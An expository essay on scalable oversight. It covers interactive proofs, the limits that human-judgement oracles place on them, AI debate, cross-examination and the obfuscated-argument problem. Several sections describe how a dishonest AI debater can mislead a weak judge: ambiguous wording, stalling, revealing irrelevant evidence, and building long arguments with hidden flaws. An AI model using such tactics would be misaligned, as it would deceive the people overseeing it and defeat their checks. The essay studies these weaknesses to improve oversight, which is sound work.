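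The proof turns a statement of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move..." into a long arithmetic expression and then checks it one variable at a time. The powers in the expression could double at every step, so the protocol also has to keep reducing them.

The equality also requires that no conversation of this kind can verify answers to problems outside PSPACE. This holds because a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation between the judge and the AI, one at a time, and work out the AI's best chance of convincing her.

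This guarantee lets H, the algorithm that stands in for the human judge, check any claim in PSPACE, and the AI's power and motives don't affect how often H is wrong. But H learns only that the claim is true. The AI's messages in sum-check are formulas and numbers, so a reviewer could become nearly certain that a piece of code never fails and still not know how it works. She would be right to approve it, but she couldn't explain it to a colleague or safely change it.

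### Reading less and computing less

If an ordinary proof has one false line among ten thousand, a judge who reads three lines at random will probably miss it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem says that an AI can rewrite any witness for a problem in NP so that spot-checks work. The rewriting spreads the effect of any error across the whole text. The judge tosses a few coins to choose which symbols to read, and she reads the same number however long the proof is. The right rewritten proof of a true claim always passes, while any purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so ten independent checks let a false claim through with probability at most 1/1024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a version in which the judge reads only three bits. The AI has to fix the text before she chooses where to look, or it could adjust its answers to her questions.

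Computer scientists have designed interactive proofs for customers who pay someone else to run a long computation. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, presents a protocol from a 2008 paper subtitled "Interactive Proofs for Muggles". The AI in this protocol needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The protocol divides the computation into layers and works back from the output, using sum-check to replace a claim about each layer with a claim about the layer before it. Such protocols don't yet cover every polynomial-time computation. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best known results are for computations with limited memory. The customer also needs to have the program already, because the proof confirms only that the program gave this output. The program may still be the wrong one for her purpose.

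### An honest AI may be unable to afford the proof

The definition of IP limits the judge's computing time but not the AI's. In sum-check, the honest AI has to produce the true line at every step. With 100 switches, the first line alone is a sum over 2⁹⁹ settings of the other switches. Shortcuts may help in particular cases, but the protocol doesn't guarantee any.

Proving an answer can therefore take far more computation than finding it. Suppose the honest lottery contractor tossed a coin 200 times and wants to prove that her string did not come from a 100-bit seed. Her claim is about every seed, so it belongs to coNP and has an interactive proof. She produced the string in a few minutes, but proving her claim by sum-check would require summing over all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

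No protocol would let her prove her claim in polynomial time if the generator is good, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its strings from coin tosses. If one did, anyone could run her side and the judge's side of the conversation on a single computer. The judge would usually accept a string of coin tosses and usually reject a string with a seed, so the two sides together would be a polynomial-time algorithm that tells them apart, which is impossible if the generator is good.

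A dishonest AI, by contrast, may need no computing power to make a false claim. If people train AIs with a protocol that requires more computing power than honest AIs have, the judge will reject true claims along with false ones, so its verdicts will be safe but useless.

### Human judgement as a black box

Sum-check also needs g written out as a formula, but many of the tasks people want from AI depend partly on a person's judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI to survey studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. The statistics are ordinary computation, but someone has to decide whether a flaw is clear. The paper models each such decision as a question to the black box called the human judgement oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues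 also use the black box to represent other feedback that nobody can derive from a formula, such as search results and camera readings.

The AI can fill in the oracle's answers by predicting what a person would say, but the judge has to ask a real person. Suppose the survey rests on 5,000 of these answers, and the AI has falsified one that changes the conclusion. A judge who asks a person about 50 of them, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

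Sum-check can't improve on this because the judge can't carry out its last step. Suppose g(x, y) is a person's verdict on a contract, where x is 1 if the contract includes a penalty clause and 0 if not, and y does the same for an arbitration clause. The person can judge the four possible contracts, but the last step requires a value such as g(7, 3). The lecture notes *The Sum-Check Protocol* give the judge access to the formula's value at any such point, but a person can't supply that value because no contract corresponds to x = 7 and y = 3.

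Algebra can define g(7, 3), since only one formula of the form a + bx + cy + dxy fits the four verdicts, but the judge needs all four to find it. With 40 optional clauses, she would need a person's verdict on 1.1 trillion contracts. Fortnow proves that IP = PSPACE holds again if the black box also answers questions about values like g(7, 3). A program could be built to answer such questions, but a person has no answers to them.

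### No cleverer conversation works for every black box

Chang and colleagues prove that the problem isn't limited to sum-check. Their proof uses a question that, in this example, is whether a person would approve an odd number of the 1.1 trillion contracts. A computer with little memory could answer it by asking about the contracts one at a time and tracking only whether the number of approvals so far is odd or even. So the question belongs to the version of PSPACE in which computers can consult the black box.

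Suppose the judge has time to ask a person about 1,000 contracts. Then there is some contract that she asks about with probability below one in a billion. If we reverse the person's verdict on that contract alone, the count changes from odd to even. An AI can still send the same messages as before, and the judge will almost certainly see no difference. If she accepts the claim with probability above 2/3 when it is true, she will accept it with almost the same probability when it is false, so no conversation with the AI lets her judge both cases reliably.

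Chang and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with probability 1, IP and PSPACE differ when everyone has access to a black box whose answers are random. Some coNP claims also no longer have interactive proofs, so the problem isn't limited to questions about odd and even numbers.

The PCP theorem can also fail when a claim depends on a black box, such as a person's judgment. Suppose an AI claims that there is a paragraph a person would approve, and offers one as its witness. Her verdict may depend on a single comma, so she has to see the whole paragraph, and a judge who reads only three letters can't show it to her. Fortnow constructs a black box for which spot-checks fail however the AI rewrites its witness, even if the judge can read a number of bits equal to the square root of the original witness's length. Ordinary witnesses still work, because a judge who reads the whole witness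 can ask the black box every question in full.

It is less clear how far this applies to people, whose judgements are far from random. Fortnow himself warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random black boxes, and IP = PSPACE is a good example of why. Brown-Cohen and Irving also treat human judgement as a computation, which suggests someone could in principle write it out. So these results don't rule out a protocol for human judges, but it would have to exploit something specific about how people judge.

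A neural network trained to predict human verdicts could substitute for human judgment, since a network is a formula that anyone can write out. An AI could then prove claims about the network's verdicts, but some of those verdicts would be mistaken. According to AISI's research agenda, it is still an open question which problems allow guarantees for a weak judge who faces one untrusted AI, and how closely those problems resemble real uses.

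### Why the second AI should be an opponent

Adding a second AI on the same side doesn't solve the problem. In ordinary complexity theory, a judge who questions two AIs separately, as a detective questions two suspects, can check even more than PSPACE. But Chang and colleagues show that this method also fails with random black boxes. The two AIs can agree on a false story beforehand, and the judge is still unlikely to ask about the one contract that matters.

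An opponent can point the judge to a false answer. Suppose the first AI claims that the number of approved contracts is odd, when it is even. The judge asks it to split the contracts into two halves and say whether each half contains an odd or even number of approved ones. The two answers must add up to an odd total, so exactly one is false. The opponent picks the false one, and the first AI must split that half in the same way. After 40 splits only one contract remains, and the judge settles the matter by asking a person about it. If the original claim is true, the first AI can win by answering truthfully, whichever halves the opponent picks.

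The opponent is useful because it can identify the false half and has an incentive to choose it. Without an opponent, the judge could choose halves at random, but she would have only a one-in-two chance of following the false answer at each split, and one chance in 1.1 trillion of following it through every split.

*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) proves general versions of both points. With two opposing players of unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can decide everything in PSPACE without tossing coins, whatever the black box is. If the second player moves randomly instead, the judge can decide only what a single AI could have proved to her.

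## What can two competing AIs establish before a weaker judge?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AIs against an opponent of this kind. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (whatever one AI gains, the other loses), so neither has a reason to cover for the other.

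"AI safety via debate" includes the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has now changed sides twice, and may have felt sure each time. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one AI resigns because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind.

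Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali, and an AI that abandons its line loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob would win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all possible arguments and replies, which is too large to read. But if both AIs always choose their best argument, one path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play can tell which is probably stronger by counting the score at the end, without understanding the moves.

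The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, they hope that both AIs will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can find such strategies. People could then take the trained AI's opening answer and skip the debate.

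The rule that one flaw is enough to lose the debate may feel unnatural to human judges. In competitive debating, a team loses marks if it leaves an argument unanswered. Under this rule, if Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, Alice should win. A judge may be tempted to side with Bob anyway because Alice left his moving point unanswered.

### Counting the primes below 16

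There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all, so Alice has to keep splitting the range in half, as with the contracts. Her counts for the two halves must add up to the count she is defending. If that count is false, Bob can pick a half with a false count.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
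|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but every split would have given Bob a false count to pick. If she had claimed six and told the truth throughout, the last number would have confirmed her claim whichever counts Bob picked.

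Each extra round doubles the range a debate can cover. Four rounds cover the numbers below 16, and 100 rounds cover the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. The judge still only adds pairs of counts and tests one number.

### From NP to PSPACE

Longer debates can settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues explain this for a human judge modeled as H, a polynomial-time algorithm. Below, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

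- With no statements, the answer is "yes" when H(q) is true. H works alone, so this covers the problems in P.
- With one statement x from Alice, the answer is "yes" when ∃x H(q, x). Her statement is a witness, so this covers NP.
- With a reply y from Bob, the answer is "yes" when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Complexity theorists call this class Σ₂P.
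- With n alternating statements, the answer is "yes" when ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ). A fixed n gives the class ΣₙP.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

Even a single reply from an opponent helps the judge a great deal. The delivery company that wanted the shortest round trip through 30 towns had no practical way to confirm that a trip was the shortest. In a debate, Alice names a trip and Bob wins if he can name a shorter one. The company only has to add up two sets of distances, and Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the shortest trip.

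The two lowest levels correspond to familiar training methods. An AI that learns to imitate the judge's answers is limited to problems in P, and one that learns from the judge's ratings of its answers is limited to problems in NP.

Irving and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. They take the key step from a textbook, but we can also prove that step with the same halving that settled the prime count.

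1. Take a computer that solves the problem with m bits of memory, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. If everything that determines the computer's next step counts as memory, the computer has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it ever returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever. So it must reach its answer within 2ᵐ steps, and it can then wait in its final state until step 2ᵐ.
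2. Alice claims that the computer's answer is "yes". She writes down the state she says it is in halfway through the run. This takes only m bits, so the judge can read it.
3. Bob picks the first or the second half of the run. Alice writes down the state halfway through that half, and so on.
4. After m rounds, they are arguing about a single step. H carries out that step and sees whether Alice is right.

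If the computer's answer is "yes", Alice wins by writing down the true states. If it isn't, no halfway state she invents can make both halves correct. Bob picks an incorrect half each time, until Alice has to defend a step the computer would never take. So Alice can force a win exactly when the right answer is "yes". With 300 bits of memory, the run could have more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate would take only 300 rounds.

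Debate in this form can't go beyond PSPACE because, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, a computer with polynomial memory can search through every possible debate. A conversation with a single AI has the same limit for the same reason. Debate's advantage over sum-check is that it can end with one ordinary step or one human judgement.

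### What the theorem assumes

At the end of the prime debate, the judge has tested one number, which by itself is almost no evidence of how many primes are below 16. The test settles the count only because Bob would have picked a false half if there had been one. The theorem guarantees this by assuming optimal play, in which both AIs always find their best move.

Finding the best move may take an impossible amount of computing. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take trillions of years. The theorem assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false. Real AIs may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.

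The theorem also lets us choose a different judge for each problem. In the prime debate, H knows that the two counts must add up and how to test a number. For a game of Go, H would know the rules and how to count the score. With a human judge, we have to work with whatever the person already knows and believes.

Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the AIs' abilities limit what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. If people fall short, the paper suggests choosing better judges, training them, or at least finding out which questions they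 can't judge.

Some questions will also be too hard for any debate of the permitted length. The judge should then reward an AI for admitting ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game, the debate allows 100 moves, and Alice says the game takes too long to settle. She then plays to hold out while Bob tries to win. If he wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her, and otherwise she has made her case. In practice, people would notice if the AIs claimed ignorance about everything, but they might not notice if an AI answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance.

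### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people about physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters could win by using words ambiguously. For example, there are four primes up to 10, but suppose Alice claims there are five: three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first count, she correctly lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and lists 5 and 7.

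Bob could ask her what "between" means. But in one of the physics debates, the argument depended on whether "the iceberg" included the air trapped inside it, and explaining the difference took more text than the rules allowed. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts.

Their remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob puts his question to a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, before she knew which part he would attack. If the copy answers that the range includes 5, Alice has counted 5 twice, and if it answers that the range doesn't, her second count is false. If different copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues also designed substitutes for human debates. In one, a teammate who has left the room returns and answers without knowing how the debate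 has gone.

Cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE. In the proof above, Alice could write down the computer's halfway state because its memory was small. If the memory is too large for any transcript, she can describe the halfway state only vaguely, so she can have one state in mind when she defends the first half of the run and another when she defends the second.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice for any single bit of any state in the run. The copies have no access to the later debate, so they can't adapt their answers to it. If their answers are consistent, Alice is as committed as if she had written out the whole run in advance. If her claim is false, the run they describe contains an impossible step. Bob leads the debate to that step, and the judge can check it by reading only a few bits. If Alice contradicts her copies there, Bob can show the judge their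 answers.

This lets the judge settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Alice's commitments serve as the witness, although nobody writes it out.

The added power may make training less stable. Each AI needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent may be a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if their moves differ but can't agree on a move in secret. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own. If so, training has no optimal play to approach.

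### Schemes that reach higher classes

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares debate with other ways for a weak judge to supervise strong AIs. One is amplification, in which a person answers a question with an AI's help, and the AI then learns to give that answer itself. Another is market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One AI predicts what a person will finally think about a question, while a second AI tries to say whatever will move the person furthest from that prediction.

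In this comparison, a scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a strategy that makes an optimal AI answer correctly. The judge may be unable to confirm any particular answer, and trusts it only on the assumption that the AI is optimal. Without that assumption, debate reaches only NP. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme could reach further.

| Scheme | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
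|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification or market making | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | "Yes" answers checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | Solvable by some algorithm, however slow |

Hubinger first placed amplification at PSPACE, then accepted a commenter's argument that it reaches EXP. For example, a person might want to know what one cell of a computer's memory holds at a given step of a run lasting 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The question takes only a line or two to write. The answer depends on a few cells at the step before, so the person asks the AI about those and works out the rest. The person can answer questions about the starting state directly. If the AI always gives the answer that the person would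 reach with its help, its answers are right at the start, then right one step later, and so on to the end. Pointers extend this further by letting a short message refer to a text of any length, and the person reads only the part they need.

One commenter objected that no physical machine could play these equilibria. An AI that played any of these games optimally would solve problems outside P (assuming, as most theorists do, that P differs from PSPACE), and nobody can build a machine that keeps solving such problems as they grow large. The commenter concluded that the safety arguments, which are about optimal AIs, establish nothing about the AIs people actually train. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over to real models. But he denied that this necessarily counts against the schemes, because it shows only that they need guarantees that also hold for AIs that play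 less than optimally.

Another commenter compared the results to a proof that a training algorithm would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power. He would trust an algorithm with such a proof more than one without, even though nobody has unlimited data. He also found the original proof about debate more convincing than those for the other schemes. Real debaters, he thought, might well narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, but he didn't expect amplification to work in practice by simulating a computer one step at a time.

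The objection seems right about the guarantees. It is also a reason not to read the table as a ranking from worst to best, since a scheme in a higher class may rely on an optimum that is even further out of reach. The proofs are more useful for showing how each scheme is supposed to turn small judgements into large conclusions.

### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge could still have to read a very long transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a debate by the number of bits the judge reads from the question and the transcript together. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that always gives the right verdict. The paper proves that, for a question of n bits, every problem in PSPACE needs only about log n bits, up to a constant factor. Strictly, the result is about PSPACE/poly,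 a slightly larger class in which the judge also gets fixed advice for each length of question.

The proof makes the judge's reasoning part of the debate. Suppose Alice and Bob have finished an ordinary debate, and H would need a million elementary logical steps to reach a verdict. Alice writes out the result of every step, ending with a verdict in her favour. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. A million steps are about 2²⁰, so the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step. Three more bits give Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. If H would have ruled for Alice, she can write out every step correctly, and Bob has no error to point to. Otherwise, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can point to it.

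No debate can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, could read fewer than 2ᵏ different bits across all possible debates. If the right answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to read every one of them in some debate. So 2ᵏ must be larger than n, and k larger than log₂ n. A judge who tosses coins and accepts an error rate of one in three can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

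Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is the lower limit, and the number their method uses also depends on how long H would take. If H needs n² steps, for example, the judge still reads only about 43 bits.

However, a person may need to read more than the 43 bits an algorithm would. If the disputed step is a human judgement about a contract clause, the person has to read the clause. Alice also can't write out every step of a person's reasoning when nobody knows what the steps are. The paper leaves open how questions to a human would change the count, and whether the result survives when the AIs have limited computing power.

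### When the truth wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game in which the debate may be too short to settle the question. The world is a long list of features, and the question is about some of them. Each AI gives a number between 0 and 1 as its answer, then reveals N features of its choice, one at a time. The AIs can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. After each reveal, the judge correctly updates the probability of each possible answer. The AI whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

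If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest AI wins because it can reveal all of them itself. With one more relevant feature, the debate can fail completely. Suppose a machine is safe only if all 11 of its parts are sound, and each AI may reveal ten features. All the parts are sound, but the judge initially gives each one a 1% chance of being so. The honest AI reveals ten sound parts, while the dishonest one reveals only irrelevant features, such as the colour of the paint. The judge still gives the last part a 1% chance of being sound, so the dishonest AI, which called the machine unsafe, wins.

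This failure occurs partly because the judge in the model treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them to persuade it. A shrewder judge would ask why the dishonest AI talked about paint when it could have won outright by revealing a faulty part.

On other questions, the judge can't settle on a verdict until the end. Suppose the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd. If each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last part is revealed, so both AIs do best by answering 50%. If the judge thinks faults are rare, each newly revealed fault switches the judge from near certainty that the number is even to near certainty that it is odd, or back again.

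A dishonest AI can also win by stalling. It reveals an unlikely problem that sharply lowers the judge's estimate, and the honest AI has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the honest AI runs out of turns before it can present its own case.

Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and at 70% in the other, then some optimal answers are at least 20 percentage points from the truth. But a debate can fail even when both orders give the same result. For example, the judge of the 11-part machine ends at 1% whichever AI speaks last.

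Debates go better when each feature is independent evidence for one side. The speaking order then makes no difference, and both AIs present their strongest evidence. The result can still be wrong if one side has much more evidence than it has time to present. Suppose each piece of evidence doubles the odds for its side, and there are ten pieces for "yes" and 40 for "no". If each AI can present only ten, a judge who began at 50% ends at 50%, although the full evidence favours "no" by about a billion to one. The judge would have some warning that evidence was missing, because the tenth piece for "no" was as strong as the first.

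A short debate can also be accurate when most features matter little. In one version of the game, the AIs reveal features one binary digit at a time, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. After 100 rounds, the error is less than a thousandth of L.

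The AIs in this model can reveal facts but can't make and defend general claims. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success, and their examples show why. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice could claim that all 11 parts are sound, and Bob would lose unless he could name a faulty one. The feature debate would need 1,000 rounds to establish whether an odd number of a machine's 1,000 parts are faulty, while repeated halving would need only ten.

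## Why can a false argument survive when the debaters' computing power is limited?

Repeated halving finds an error only if the honest AI can tell which half contains it. In the debate over the primes below 16, Bob could count the primes in every range himself. Barnes and colleagues describe a harder case where the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate the rest. Suppose both AIs know the true total for a very large range, and Alice overstates it by eight. She spreads the excess evenly whenever she splits a range, so after three splits the count Bob is attacking is only about one too high. From then on, roughly speaking, only one half of each range is wrong, and Bob's estimates are too rough to show him which. If he needs 17 more splits to reach a range small enough to count, he will guess his way to the error in about one of every 131,000 debates. In the others,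 Alice's final count is correct and she wins.

The theorem that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE assumes optimal play, so Bob never has to guess. Barnes's team encountered the weakness of this assumption while trying to make debate work between people.

### Debates about physics puzzles

In 2019 the team, then at OpenAI, asked people who knew physics to debate in front of judges who didn't. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. These puzzles suited the experiment because the debaters could understand them thoroughly while the judges found them very confusing.

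The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. It set the target this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. Early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters often avoided challenges by changing the subject. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. The team therefore made both sides state short claims and object to each other's claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim at a time, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

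Someone has to choose which claim to pursue, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject would only be guessing. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the rules let a debater give up a small part of her score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points and never regains them.

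The team also used cross-examination to address ambiguous wording. Uncertain claims needed a new scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Under the new rules, each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Alice then gains 0.02 points on Bob when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating leaves her about 0.09 points behind him on average.

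One problem remained after all these changes. It had already appeared in a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another, in which Barnes played both sides. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the faulty step.

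A judge might prefer the argument about perpetual motion because it is shorter and more convincing. However, the team wanted one small claim to decide each debate, because a judge can't weigh two large arguments against each other in a field she doesn't understand.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated argument problem and said that they had no fix for it. An obfuscated argument has four features:

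- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to come across one of those steps.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

Bob's best honest reply is that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice needs little computation to make the argument, but Bob has to solve an intractable problem to beat it.

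Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play may require impossible amounts of computing. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose. In their recipe, Alice picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She asserts it, argues that it implies her answer, and defends both the claim and the implication in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough unchallenged falsehoods to support her answer easily.

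They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither side can check, such as "the 10³⁰th digit of π is even". She then makes two claims, first that A is true and second that if A is true, F is true. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, Alice's second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which.

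Alice can defend these two claims with four more, using two further statements, B and C, that nobody can check.

| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

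In every case, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Bob can prove that one of them is false, since F is false, but he would need to know the digits of π to find out which.

### A number whose factors are out of reach

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. It is the product of two primes so large that no known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. In the debate, Bob says the number has a prime factor smaller than itself, and Alice says it doesn't.

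Bob can be sure that he is right without knowing a factor. To see how, take 91. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. A computer can do this kind of test on a 617-digit number in well under a second. Bob therefore argues as follows:

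1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as having factors.

Since the test says that RSA-2048 has factors, it does.

Alice picks a number X and replies:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

She chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range whose claim is false, in at most about 2,000 steps. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which she divides all the possible factors into many ranges. At most two of her claims are false, and Bob can find them only by checking every range.

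Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, that it contains a mistake somewhere but she can't tell where. As the debate goes deeper into either argument, it reaches a statement that one side calls certain and the other calls very probable but possibly wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob may be able to convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, while his failure to find a factor wouldn't be evidence for her argument. But he can make this case only because the two arguments look so different.

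### What the judge sees

In a harder case, Bob's honest argument is also long and depends on every step being right. Alice says it contains a flaw that she can't locate. Bob may be unable to convince the judge that Alice would have found any real flaw. That claim may be false, he may not know whether it's true, or he may know it only from long experience. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and for each one, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument and the other disagrees.

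Her only remaining way to tell the arguments apart is to check individual steps. Every step of Bob's argument is correct, but so is almost every step of Alice's. If Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and checking 100 different steps has only a 1 in 10 chance.

A judge can be highly confident in each step of a long argument and still have little reason to trust its conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and she is 99% confident in each. Her confidence in the conclusion should be only about 0.004%. To be 90% confident in it, she would have to be about 99.99% confident in each step. An honest argument, judged carefully step by step, can therefore seem almost certain to be wrong.

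Barnes and Christiano ran into a milder form of this problem in their physics debates. When they wrote out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, one had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between confidence levels of nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. If she were 99% confident in each claim, an argument that depended on 60 independent claims would leave her only 55% confident in its conclusion.

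### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude from this that, in general, if the debaters have to run in polynomial time, people can trust only the conclusions of debates about problems in MA. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur, Babai's names for an untrusted prover and a verifier with limited time. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Merlin can send a single message of polynomial length that Arthur can check in polynomial time. Arthur may toss coins, and the limits on his error are the same as in an interactive proof.

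MA is NP with a judge who can toss coins, and many theorists suspect that the two classes are equal. MA lies inside Σ₂P, the class of problems that debate with optimal play can solve with one statement from Alice and one reply from Bob. Without optimal play, debate therefore loses most of the gain over NP that Irving and colleagues had hoped for.

A false argument can survive because limited debaters can't search an argument that is too long for them to write out. For example, Alice may claim that the first player can force a win in a board game where a full winning strategy is too long to write down. If Bob played optimally, he would find any sequence of moves that defeats her strategy. With only polynomial time, he may miss it, so the judge can conclude little from his defeat about whether one exists.

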